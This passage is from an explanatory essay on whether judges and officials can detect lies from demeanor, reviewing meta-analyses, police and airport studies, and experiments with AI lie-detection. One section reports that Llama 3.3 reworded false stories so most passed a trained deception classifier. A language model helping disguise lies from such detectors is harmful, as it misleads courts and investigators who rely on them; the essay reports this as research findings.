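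Levine and Park's formula predicts that an observer with these typical scores will be right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten is a lie, and about 48% if nine in ten are. Bond and DePaulo offered similar estimates in 2006. They added that base rates may also change how people behave, since observers have some idea where to expect lies and liars would do best to choose trusting targets.

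Markowitz and Levine (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. They had four language models judge written statements and transcripts after reading the principles of one of seven theories of deception. With truth-default theory, the models judged 88% of the statements to be true. One set of transcripts came from interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, and 94 of the 112 denials were honest. Working from the principles alone, the models were right about 74% of these denials, but only 51% of a set of opinions about friends, half of which were false. They were no better at telling lies from truths in the cheating interviews, where they judged 17% of the lies and 15% of the truths to be lies.

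Changing the theory affected how often the models judged statements true far more than it affected their accuracy. The share judged true ranged from 32% to 88%, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. Markowitz and Levine compare the models' overall accuracy, 54.6%, with Bond and DePaulo's average for people, which they still use as the benchmark twenty years later.

The sceptics therefore should not assume that the 54% figure applies in every courtroom. Where most witnesses are honest, a judge who tends to believe people will be right more often than that without being any better at detecting lies. The likelihood ratio is a safer figure to apply to courts from laboratory studies, since it does not change with the proportion of people who lie, as long as observers stay equally suspicious.

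People in experiments must also choose between "truth" and "lie", which is unusual in daily life. Bond and DePaulo think people outside the laboratory accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true, so the 56% of statements judged true may understate everyday trust. A trial is probably closer to the experiments in this respect, because the opposing lawyer will often suggest that the witness is lying.

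### Conditions closer to a trial

Bond and DePaulo also found that people who could only see the speaker were less accurate than those who could hear the words. People whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better than others who judged the same statements.

In their controlled comparisons, receivers who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. This slightly favors the trial judge, who may watch a witness for hours, while most receivers see a stranger for less than a minute. But receivers found it slightly harder to separate lies from truths when speakers had time to plan them, and witnesses usually have months to prepare.

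Questioning the speaker in person did not clearly help. People who talked with the speaker were more inclined to believe them than people who watched the conversation, but in the controlled comparisons they were no better at telling lies from truths. But these were ordinary conversations, without a lawyer's preparation or a file of documents. In Levine's work, merely asking questions makes a speaker more believable without improving accuracy, while asking questions designed to draw out useful information can improve it.

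Studies can also be wrong about who lied. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of computer programs that look for lies in people's words, found that reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher in studies that could not verify which statements were true. The same may not hold for studies of human judges, but an error of that size would exceed the four-point advantage over guessing that Bond and DePaulo found, and in this direction it would make people seem better at detecting lies than they are.

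Bond and DePaulo's main reservation is that experiments remove most of the information people normally use to detect lies. The person judging a statement must decide at once, without knowing what the speaker stands to gain or being able to check anything. The experiments also require everyone to lie, including people who would ordinarily refuse, so a speaker's reputation for honesty is no help. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. They usually say that the discovery took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or another person.

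In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested two explanations for why behavior helps so little in detecting lies. One is that people look for the wrong cues, and the other is that liars offer few good ones.

People can detect lies more accurately with structured techniques, such as scoring the content of a transcript or holding back evidence during an interview to see whether the speaker contradicts it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* puts accuracy with these techniques at around 70%. Because they depend mainly on what a person says, their accuracy supports the sceptics' advice to concentrate on content. A court would still have plenty of doubt. If an observer judged 70% of lies and 70% of truths correctly, a judgment of "lying" would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and would raise the probability that the speaker was lying from 10% to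 21%.

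## Gaze aversion and other supposed signs of lying

*A World of Lies* (Global Deception Research Team, 2006) reports two surveys that together covered 75 countries and 43 languages. For the first, researchers asked 20 men and 20 women in each of 58 countries, "How can you tell when people are lying?" Nearly two-thirds (64%) answered that liars avoid eye contact, far more than gave any other answer. About 28% said that liars are nervous, and a quarter mentioned body movements or incoherent speech. Gaze aversion was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries. It was rarest in the United Arab Emirates, where 20% mentioned it.

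People may hold beliefs that don't come to mind when someone asks an open question, so the team also gave a questionnaire to new volunteers in 63 countries. This time 72% said that liars make less eye contact than usual. They agreed less about nervousness, with 55% saying that liars act nervous and 27% that they act calm. Most of the volunteers were students, but those aged 30 or over gave similar answers about eye contact.

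The team doubts that people learned to associate looking away with lying by watching liars, and suggests that the belief began as a warning to children. Parents cannot watch their children all the time, so they teach them that lying is shameful and that the shame will show. People in many cultures associate looking away with shame. The team concedes that this explanation is speculative, but it would account for why the belief spreads whether or not it is true.

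### What liars do

*Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 studies to test whether liars behave differently from people telling the truth. Nearly three-quarters of the cues had no relation to lying, according to *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), an experiment on people's beliefs about cues.

Gaze aversion had almost no relation to lying. Hartwig and Bond converted DePaulo's figures into correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and found a correlation with lying of .05 for gaze aversion, .02 for shifting posture and .04 for fidgeting. The more useful cues were mostly in what people said. Liars gave fewer details (−.20), and their stories were somewhat less plausible and less logically ordered. A few of the more useful cues were features of demeanor, such as a slightly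 higher-pitched voice (.14).

These correlations are small. Suppose half of a set of statements are lies, and a judge calls the less detailed half lies and the rest true. With a correlation of −.20, the judge would be right about 58% of the time. A judge who went by gaze aversion alone would be right about 52% of the time.

Some practitioners of neuro-linguistic programming, a commercial self-improvement method, teach that people look up to the observer's left when they lie. The three studies in *The Eyes Don't Have It*, one of which examined real lies told in public, found no such pattern. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) cites an experiment in which liars held deliberate eye contact for longer than honest people did, contrary to the popular belief that liars look away. But *Nonverbal cues to deception*, a mock-crime experiment in China, found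 that the time people spend looking away may be a sign of lying. Even if both results hold for the people filmed, a judge watching one witness would not know which to apply.

The weak cues that remain may be partly an illusion. According to Brennen and Magnussen, the psychologist Timothy Luke found in his 2019 paper *Lessons from Pinocchio* that researchers had coded cues in very flexible ways and underreported results that were not statistically significant. The literature also contained more significant results than studies of that size should produce.

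Suppose that liars blink no more than honest people, and that 20 laboratories each compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. On average, one laboratory will find a statistically significant difference by chance. In a study that small, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so the laboratory will report a sizable effect. If the other 19 don't publish, readers will see what looks like good evidence for a cue that does not exist.

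Luke simulated research on cues to lying with different sample sizes, effect sizes and amounts of publication bias. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) report in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that a slight bias toward significant results could have produced the existing evidence even if people could not spot lies from any verbal or nonverbal cue. Luke also found weaker evidence for cues that researchers had studied more often.

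The simulations show that every cue could be worthless, but observers' accuracy suggests that not all of them are. People cannot beat guessing unless lies differ from truths in some way, and Bond and DePaulo found that observers beat it by almost the same small margin in unpublished studies as in published ones. The difference may be in the words, or it may come from a few people who lie very badly.

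### Wrong beliefs or weak signals

Teaching observers the right signs of lying should help a great deal if they fail because they look for the wrong ones, but very little if lying produces only weak signs. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to compare these explanations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the model to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has cancer, which a doctor judges from symptoms, or whether a speaker is lying, which an observer judges from behavior. The model measures how closely each cue is related to the truth and how closely it is related to the observer's verdict.

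Hartwig and Bond first calculated which cues were associated with observers' judgments that a speaker was lying, using studies of 4,638 speakers and 18,837 observers. They did not ask observers what they relied on, because that would only have produced the usual answers about eye contact.

| Cue | Correlation with a verdict of lying | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the other person's gaze | .28 | .05 |
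| Seeming nervous | .30 | .12 |
| A high-pitched voice | .07 | .14 |
| A detailed account | −.37 | −.20 |
| A plausible account | −.47 | −.11 |
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |

Observers tended to disbelieve people who looked away, but 30 of the 66 cues were more closely related to their judgments of honesty. An implausible story counted against a speaker more than averted eyes did. Survey answers are therefore a poor guide to how people judge whether someone is lying.

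Most cues associated with verdicts of lying were also associated with actual lying. Across 57 cues, the strength of a cue's correlation with verdicts of lying correlated .59 with the strength of its correlation with actual lying, and .72 in studies that measured both on the same speakers. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that observers consistently interpreted in the wrong direction. But observers greatly overestimated how strongly the cues indicated lying, since the average cue was nearly three times as strongly related to their verdicts as to actual lying.

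The last row of the table is a troubling exception. Seeming incompetent was more closely related to being judged a liar than any other cue, but it was almost unrelated to actually lying. The estimate for actual lying comes from only three studies with 90 speakers, so it may be inaccurate, but witnesses who seem out of their depth have reason to worry about being wrongly disbelieved.

Hartwig and Bond then broke observers' accuracy into three parts:

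accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two predictions match)

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

All four figures are correlations, so .21 does not mean that observers were right 21% of the time. The .36, the smallest of the three parts, is for several cues combined. The .93 means that a formula predicting who is lying and a formula predicting whom observers will accuse give very similar results.

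Observers fail mostly because the cues to lying are weak. If observers used exactly the right cues, the .93 would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. In lens-model studies of other subjects, cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80. If cues predicted lying that well and the .93 stayed the same, accuracy would rise to .47.

Hartwig and Bond could not measure the .93 directly, so they estimated it by dividing .21 by the other two figures, which assumes that the formulas' errors are unrelated. In other fields such errors are slightly related, and allowing for this lowers the figure to between .73 and .86. Even at .73, perfect use of the cues would raise accuracy only to about .27.

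A second weakness is that a correlation between a cue and observers' judgments cannot show that observers used the cue. Some of the strongest cues are general impressions, such as whether a speaker seems ambivalent, and observers may see ambivalence because they already suspect the speaker. Hartwig and Bond knew of no study that had broken these impressions down into specific behaviors.

Their result suggests that interviewers should try to make liars easier to recognize, and some methods do this. In an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, everyone touched a briefcase, but only the liars stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found the person's fingerprints on the briefcase, both groups gave innocent explanations and observers could not tell them apart. Liars often denied having been near the briefcase when interviewers asked whether they had touched it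 without mentioning the fingerprints. A denial that contradicts the evidence is a much stronger sign of lying than averted eyes, and it would appear in a transcript.

### What people know about deceptive wording

A study from October 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues), tested people's knowledge of lying by asking them to fool a computer program rather than describe lying or catch a liar. The researchers had trained the program on true and invented personal stories, and it classified 78% of new ones correctly. Each volunteer had up to ten attempts to rewrite one story so that a lie would seem true or a truth would seem like a lie, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. They saw the program's classification after each attempt.

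One invented story described a breakfast with a niece, including "the most delicious and tasty waffles known to man". The program classified the story as false with 84% confidence. After a volunteer toned the description down to waffles with whipped cream and "a good amount of blueberries", the program classified the story as true with 78% confidence.

The volunteers reversed the program's verdict in about half of the cases, in both directions. According to one theory of memory, real experiences leave traces of sights and sounds, while invented ones leave more traces of thinking. When the volunteers wanted a lie to seem true, they used more words about perception relative to words about thought. When they wanted a truth to seem like a lie, they did the opposite. These changes matched the theory's predictions, although people describe the signs of lying badly when asked.

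This supports Hartwig and Bond's view that people know more about lying than they can say. But the volunteers were trying to fool a single program, and some of their changes may have worked because of its quirks. Pfründer and colleagues argue that the volunteers had not simply learned from the feedback, and propose having people try to fool human judges next. The study also used only written words, so it did not test whether people have similar hidden knowledge of faces.

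People did much worse when Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 of them directly whether liars use each of 17 features of speech more than, less than or as much as honest people. They got an average of 5.5 right, about what they would have scored by guessing at random. Many thought that liars correct themselves more often than honest people, but the opposite is true. Participants with more accurate beliefs gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements, but they were no better at recognizing lies. That would make sense if most lies contain too few signs of deception for even a well-informed observer to recognize them.

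### Honest demeanor

In a 2011 paper, Levine and colleagues tested how much honest demeanor affects accuracy. They selected recordings of speakers whom earlier viewers had found especially believable or unbelievable. They grouped these into sets in which honest speakers seemed honest and liars seemed dishonest, and sets in which the reverse was true. Observers were right roughly 70–80% of the time when manner matched truthfulness, but only 30–40% of the time, well below chance, when it did not.

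These results help explain why average accuracy is so close to chance. If manner is unrelated to honesty, about half of speakers will seem as honest as they are, and the rest will give the wrong impression. An observer who correctly judges 75% of the first group and 35% of the second will be right 55% of the time overall, almost exactly the usual average. That observer would respond strongly and consistently to manner but learn almost nothing about who was lying.

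The experiments used extreme speakers on purpose, so the gap will be smaller for an ordinary mix of people. Still, in 14 groups of speakers that Hartwig and Bond analyzed, observers were less likely to suspect people with babyish facial features.

When a case depends on two witnesses, an awkward one who is telling the truth and a relaxed one who is lying, a judge who relies on their manner will probably believe the liar. The judge will also feel as confident as in a case where manner and truthfulness match.

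### Whether software finds signals that people miss

Weak signals might still be useful to a computer, which can measure more of them than a person and doesn't tire. General-purpose AI models have not yet shown much of an advantage. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news release, describes 12 experiments by Markowitz and Levine with more than 19,000 simulated judges. The researchers created these judges by telling an AI model to act as various kinds of people. The judges assessed video and audio-only recordings of people speaking.

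In one experiment, the AI judges recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because they judged most speakers to be lying. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell lies from truths separately from that bias, works out to about 0.21, close to the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people. When speakers instead gave opinions about their friends, the AI judges tended to believe them.

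The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2024. Newer models might do better, although the four models that Markowitz and Levine tested in 2026 were, on average, only about as accurate as people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate. Letting the models look up passages from deception research made no difference to their accuracy.

Computer programs trained on labeled lies and truths do better than people. Pfründer and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 74% across 3,653 of them. If a program judged 74% of lies and 74% of truths correctly, its accusations would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with 1.2 for people's. But these programs analyze words, so their accuracy is a reason to study what witnesses say rather than how they look.

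Anyone with access to a language model can also mislead them. In the rewriting experiment, Llama 3.3 reworded lies so that 91% passed as true within ten attempts. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35% of the lies passed on the first try. A lawyer who redrafts a client's statement could unintentionally have the same effect.

A court would also need people to make good use of a program's verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a score from a fictitious lie-detection program. The researchers chose the scores so that the program was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants then gave their own scores.

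Participants with the accurate program judged less accurately than the program did alone. The probability that a randomly chosen truth would receive a more favorable score than a randomly chosen lie was .90 for the program alone and .76 for people using it. On a 100-point scale, participants moved the program's accusations an average of 17 points toward "truthful", but its findings of honesty only 3 points toward "deceptive". They disagreed most with its most confident accusations.

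The scale may explain some of that last result, because participants' sliders started in the middle, farther from a confident score than from a hesitant one. But the sliders also started there when the program found a statement honest, and in those cases the size of the disagreement did not grow with the program's confidence. The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to detect lies and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Similarly, in earlier research, a real program was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

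### Folk cues among police officers and judges

People who assess honesty for a living have much the same beliefs as everyone else. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* reports that 73% of 99 British police officers named gaze aversion when asked which cues they used. *Strong, but Wrong* describes another survey, in which police officers, prosecutors and judges thought gaze aversion and extra body movement were strong signs of lying. Brennen and Magnussen report that in 2018 a Norwegian organization that trains legal professionals advertised a course called "Spot a liar", which promised to teach them when body language reveals lies.

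These beliefs may do more harm in a courtroom than in a laboratory. Hartwig and Bond found that ordinary observers rely on gaze less than they think, but suggested that the stereotype of a liar might come to mind more readily for legal professionals because they judge honesty so often. Judges also have to explain why a witness seemed dishonest, and they may cite gaze aversion, as two-thirds of people worldwide would.

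Vincent Denault and Danielle Bozin, researchers in criminology and law, examined 602 Australian cases from 1986 to 2020. A Newswise release on their study reports that in 45 of the cases, or about 7%, the courts explicitly used a witness's body language to assess credibility. Fourteen of the 45 were appeals. Some lawyers relied on discredited cues such as a failure to make eye contact, while others urged caution, especially with Aboriginal witnesses.

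The 7% does not measure how often demeanor affected a result, because a judge may mention body language after deciding on other grounds, or may be swayed by it and leave it out of the judgment. Denault thinks the 45 cases are a small part of a much larger number.

In a third of those cases, the court referred to body language only vaguely. "Did the judge think a witness was lying because they scratched their nose?" Denault asks. Appeal judges could not tell from the judgment, so they could not correct such a mistake.

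## The claim that experienced officials do better when the stakes are real

Police officers who say that looking away is a sign of lying might still judge suspects well, since people can often do things they explain badly. Some psychologists and lawyers believe that experienced officials can judge well in this way, and doubt that results from studies of students apply to a detective questioning a murder suspect.

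The best-known reason for this doubt is Ekman's theory that a liar's strong feelings show in behavior. He and Wallace Friesen called this leakage in 1969. The feelings may include fear, guilt and delight at fooling someone. Ekman and Friesen expected people to control their faces best and their legs and feet worst. Ekman later became known for his work on micro-expressions, which are facial expressions of hidden emotion that last a fifth of a second or less.

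In the Paul Ekman Group's *Spotting lies in court*, Ekman argues that a courtroom is a poor place to look for involuntary signs of lying. He says that by the time of the trial, months or years later, a guilty defendant has rehearsed, feels less emotion, and may have told the false story often enough to believe it. Lawyers often ask questions that can be answered with a yes or no. Innocent defendants may be terrified that nobody will believe them, and their fear can look like guilt. Ekman thinks the police officer or social worker who conducts the first interview has the best chance of spotting a lie. His company sells training in reading faces, so he has a financial interest in the theory. Even if he is right, the theory offers little support to a judge who relies on a witness's demeanor years after the event.

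Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016), argue that people register lies without knowing it. Calling someone a liar can damage a relationship or the accuser's reputation. The researchers think suspicions therefore stay out of awareness until believing the liar would do more harm than making the accusation.

Legal scholars such as Max Minzner object that the lie-detection experiments leave out context, motive and cross-examination, which help people in a courtroom decide whom to believe.

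### Whether strong motives give liars away

Leakage requires liars to feel something and the feeling to show. The evidence that liars feel more nervous is much better than the evidence that they look more nervous. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, by the psychologists Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher, describes two experiments on ferry passengers, some of whom were smuggling an object for the researchers. The smugglers said afterwards that they had felt considerably more nervous than the other passengers. In the second experiment, two research assistants approached the passengers and pretended to look for someone. People who watched recordings of these encounters thought the smugglers looked less nervous than the innocent passengers, and were right about who was smuggling only 39% of the time.

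Vrij and Fisher suggest that the smugglers tried to seem calm, while the innocent passengers saw less need to. People also move less when they are thinking hard, so the effort of lying may itself reduce fidgeting.

Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies in which researchers had varied how much speakers wanted to succeed. Lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when the speakers were motivated, as Ekman would expect. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations, which would be two or three percentage points if it converts in the same way as their other comparisons. But across the whole literature, observers were right 53.9% of the time about motivated speakers and 53.4% about unmotivated ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

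Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest speakers seemed. Observers judged 57% of unmotivated speakers' statements to be true, compared with 53% of motivated speakers'. In silent video the figures were 54% and 47%, but motivation made no reliable difference to how truthful speakers sounded. The motivated and unmotivated speakers came from different studies, and adjusting for other differences between those studies cut the overall gap from about four points to under two. Still, Bond and DePaulo concluded that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. That would apply to innocent defendants, who have at least as strong a motive to be believed as guilty ones.

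Vrij and Fisher cite a meta-analysis that found the same pattern of differences between liars and truth-tellers at low and high stakes. This weakens an objection Ekman's supporters can raise, that a cash prize is nothing like a prison sentence. High stakes probably make both liars and honest people more nervous, so the difference between them stays much the same.

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, objects that the reply is often circular. Defenders of the theory treat an experiment's failure to find signs of lying as evidence that the stakes were too low, then use the low stakes to explain the failure. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much a liar must stand to lose before signs appear.

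Levine also explains why researchers keep finding signs of lying that don't appear in later studies. A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond found that 144 formulas, each combining several cues to predict who was lying, were right 68% of the time on average, whether the stakes were high or low. But researchers usually fit and test such a formula on the same recordings. If the liars in those recordings happen to nod a lot, the formula will treat nodding as a sign of lying, even though honest people may nod more in the next set. Levine thinks most formulas would do much worse on new speakers.

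Research has also given little support to predictions about which parts of the body reveal hidden feelings. Bond and DePaulo found that observers could not tell lies from truths when they saw only a speaker's face or only the body, though the result for the body is uncertain because few studies have isolated it. Vrij and Fisher report no evidence that micro-expressions distinguish liars from honest people, or that learning to see them improves accuracy. A 2013 report by the research organization RAND was more favorable, finding that analysts could link micro-expressions to deception by going through video frame by frame. However, it concluded that this method takes too many hours to use in real time.

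### Experience and training

The studies Bond and DePaulo collected included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In the 20 direct comparisons with other people, they did no better. Across all studies they averaged 54.5% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for everyone else, and most of that gap disappeared after statistical adjustment. In another 2006 meta-analysis, by Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer, professionals averaged 55.5% and others 54.2%. That difference, if real, amounts to about one more correct judgment in every 77 statements.

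These averages combine many occupations, so one occupation could still do well. Ten Brinke and colleagues suggest that Secret Service agents outperform police officers because the agents care about accuracy and the police care about convictions. That is possible, but both groups and individuals can score well on a short test by luck. Bond and DePaulo explain the occasional 70% result this way. In Levine's experiments, liars who looked honest also misled experienced government agents.

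The professionals did differ from other people in being more suspicious. They judged 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for others. Ekman saw an extreme form of this when he first gave his own test to police officers, many of whom judged every person on the tape to be lying. Judging everyone to be lying catches every liar but doesn't help an officer tell who is honest.

Years of practice may help so little because officials get poor feedback, which Ekman himself lists among the reasons people fail to detect lies. A customs officer who lets a smuggler through, for example, will probably never find out.

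Training gives people feedback and better information, so it should improve accuracy if signs of lying exist. Levine summarizes three meta-analyses that all found a small improvement; in the earliest, accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. But trained observers mostly became more suspicious. In one comparison Levine gives, they caught 55% of lies instead of 49%, while their accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. At those rates, they would accuse a liar about 1.25 times as often as a truth-teller, compared with about 1.17 times without training.

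The most recent of the three, by Valerie Hauch and colleagues in the journal *Communication Research* (2014), separated training in what people say from training in how they behave. According to Vrij and Fisher, training in verbal cues had a medium-sized effect and training in nonverbal cues had a small one. In one experiment, observers who learned the visual signs of lying from a well-known police interrogation manual did worse than untrained observers.

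Even the small gains may have little to do with what the lessons teach. In 2005 Levine and colleagues taught one group cues that earlier research supported, taught another group cues that it had found useless, and left a third group untrained. The group taught useless cues detected lies better than the untrained group, and the group taught supported cues did worst. The researchers then checked the recordings, which showed only two speakers, and found that three of the four supported cues were signs of honesty in those speakers.

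In a later experiment, Levine and colleagues taught people cues that they already knew would work on their own recordings. Those people were 58% accurate, compared with 56% for people who learned useless cues and 50% for the untrained. Judges could not be trained this way for a witness nobody has tested, because no one would know which cues work for that witness.

### Real suspects and real trials

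The best evidence for skilled lie detection comes from police interviews. Samantha Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull (2004) showed 99 British police officers clips of real suspects being interviewed about crimes such as murder, rape and arson. The researchers had used other evidence, including forensic findings, independent witnesses and later confessions, to identify which statements were true and which were false. The officers were right about 65% of the time. If they were equally accurate on truths and lies, their accusations would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 1.2 for ordinary observers in the laboratory.

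This is a real improvement, but the clips showed fewer than 20 suspects, some of whom may have been bad liars. The police had also established the truth in these cases, which may be easier when the lies are clumsy. And since all the observers were police officers, the study cannot show that their experience made the difference.

The officers could hear the suspects as well as see them, and those who said they paid attention to the story tended to be more accurate. Those who named more of the interrogation manual's signs, such as gaze aversion, were less accurate. Officers whom Vrij and Mann asked about a selection of the clips thought the suspects looked more nervous when telling the truth. So although the 65% accuracy shows that officers can sometimes detect serious lies, it provides little support for the idea that fear gives liars away.

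In trial footage, it is even harder to establish who lied. In 2015 Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 121 clips from real trials and trained software to sort them into lies and truths. The software was right between 60% and 75% of the time and did better than people. But the researchers labeled the clips largely by case outcomes, such as guilty verdicts and exonerations. If jurors convict a man partly because he looks shifty, his denials are labeled as lies, and software trained on those labels may learn what makes jurors suspicious.

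### Whether people detect lies without knowing it

Ten Brinke and colleagues think researchers have been asking people the wrong question. In one experiment they cite, people watched speakers who were lying or telling the truth, then sorted words into categories just after seeing flashes of the speakers' faces that were too brief to notice. They recognized words such as "deception" faster after a liar's face and words such as "honesty" faster after an honest speaker's. In other experiments, people's skin cooled when they watched someone lie, a reaction that usually accompanies a feeling of threat. In bargaining games, people whose partner had secretly lied to them were less interested in dealing with that partner again.

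If awareness interferes with detecting lies, people should do better when they think less, and several studies support this. In one, observers who watched 15 seconds of video were up to 15% more accurate than those who watched three minutes. In another, people whose brain damage made it hard to follow speech were right 60% of the time, compared with 47% for healthy observers. In a third, observers who were offered a reward for accuracy and told that the task measured intelligence were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those who thought the task unimportant.

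The result for brain-damaged patients is the most useful to those who defend judging lies from demeanor, because it suggests that the face or voice sometimes holds information that words obscure. But ten Brinke and colleagues accept that the effects in the word-sorting experiments are modest. Their article also lists 36 predictions and cites no related study for more than three-quarters of them, including the idea that people will detect lies better with a full bladder or a gun pointed at their face.

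Unconscious perception can also work only as far as liars give off perceptible cues, a limit that ten Brinke and colleagues acknowledge in their theory. Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that these cues are weak. Some of them, such as a lack of detail and equivocal language, are not part of demeanor.

If the theory is right, judges in particular should be good at detecting lies. The law expects them to disbelieve people, so making an accusation carries little social risk for them, and a mistake may send someone to prison. They should therefore become aware of their suspicions and reach more accurate verdicts, but the studies of professionals show no such advantage. If the knowledge stays unconscious, a court has no obvious way to use it. Judges have to reflect on the evidence and give reasons, and they can hardly treat a case as unimportant in the hope of judging it better.

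### Behavior detection at American airports

The largest official attempt to read people's behavior was Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a program at American airports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing in 2003. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

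SPOT officers worked in pairs, watching and briefly talking to passengers in the security line. They had learned 94 indicators related to stress, fear and deception, including avoiding eye contact, covering the mouth while speaking and a strong body odor. They added up points for the indicators they saw, and a passenger who reached a set total had to undergo a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which together took about 13 minutes. If further signs took the passenger past a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police. TSA's planners assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

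The officers did not apply the signs consistently. GAO interviewed 25 of them, and 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviors differently. Over two years, some officers pulled aside 26 passengers for every 160 hours they worked, and others pulled aside none. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than the officer's experience or performance scores.

At the 49 airports GAO studied, officers pulled aside about 61,000 passengers in those two years. They referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or one in 167 of those pulled aside. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned how later investigations turned out, so they could not tell whether any referral had identified a terrorist.

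A low arrest rate does not prove that the program failed, because hardly any passengers are planning an attack. If one in ten million were, an accusation by an officer as accurate as those in the British police study would have only about a one in five million chance of being right. Officers could still be useful if the passengers they chose for a search were more dangerous than passengers chosen at random.

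The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned a study to test this. The study reported in 2011 that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO found the comparison unfair. The officers who searched passengers knew which ones SPOT had selected and might have searched them more thoroughly. At one airport, officers chose passengers for the random group by calling out whatever number came to mind.

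The scoring also biased the comparison of arrests in SPOT's favor. Suppose a passenger needed four points for a search and six for a call to the police (TSA keeps the real thresholds secret). Passengers selected by SPOT would start the search with at least four points, so they would need at most two more for a call to the police. Randomly selected passengers would usually start at or near zero. They were therefore less likely to meet a police officer, and only passengers who met an officer could be arrested.

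In a smaller study of a similar program abroad, passengers whom officers selected for their behavior were more likely than randomly selected passengers to face further questioning by airport security. The difference disappeared when researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result more to profiling than to observation of behavior.

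GAO recommended that TSA limit the program's funding until it had valid evidence that the signs worked. The department disagreed and accused GAO of introducing errors into its analysis of the 2011 data. GAO replied that it had repeated the study's methods and obtained broadly similar results, but considered the underlying data unreliable.

TSA then cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them to support, which left 28 of the 36 signs with no valid evidence. The list included the way a person swallows and how wide the eyes are open. The department answered that some signs were common sense. Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing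 For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program* quotes its example of exposed wires on a person, which are a good reason to stop someone but have nothing to do with demeanor.

TSA began moving its behavior detection officers into ordinary screening work in fiscal year 2017, and by early fiscal 2018 it had ended the separate program and abolished their job. GAO puts the transfer at about 2,660 screeners and $196 million. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), screeners trained in behavior detection still used it, mostly to support dog teams, and in October 2019 TSA added checks for unlawful profiling. In 2025 the government ended Quiet Skies, a separate program in which undercover air marshals watched selected travelers (The Hill, *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*).

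SPOT officers had training, years of practice and real stakes, but after a decade TSA could not show that they could identify dangerous passengers. This does not prove that they were unable to. Their task was also harder than a judge's in some ways, because they had seconds with each passenger and were looking for harmful intentions as well as lies.

### Context, motive and cross-examination

The lawyers' complaint about missing context holds up better under these tests than the claims about stakes and experience. Bond and DePaulo argue against dismissing all the laboratory work, noting that researchers have studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. But their main reservation, like the lawyers', is about missing context, such as a speaker's motive to lie. Jurors, for example, give less weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert was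 paid.

There is also good evidence that the right kind of questioning helps. In a 2014 airport experiment that Levine describes, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando gave security agents two weeks of training in one of two methods. Some agents learned to look for suspicious signs, and others learned an active method that focused on what passengers said. When the researchers sent mock passengers through security, the agents who looked for signs caught 3% of them, while the others caught about two-thirds. That gap is large, though a full comparison would also need the number of genuine passengers each group wrongly suspected.

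Cross-examination may work in a similar way, especially when the lawyer has documents that the witness must explain. Experiments with a minute of video and no questions therefore probably underestimate how well a court can detect lies. But a fee, a motive or a contradictory answer would appear in the transcript, so this objection gives a judge no reason to rely on a witness's demeanor.

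## Whether seeing a witness's face helps, from veils to video links

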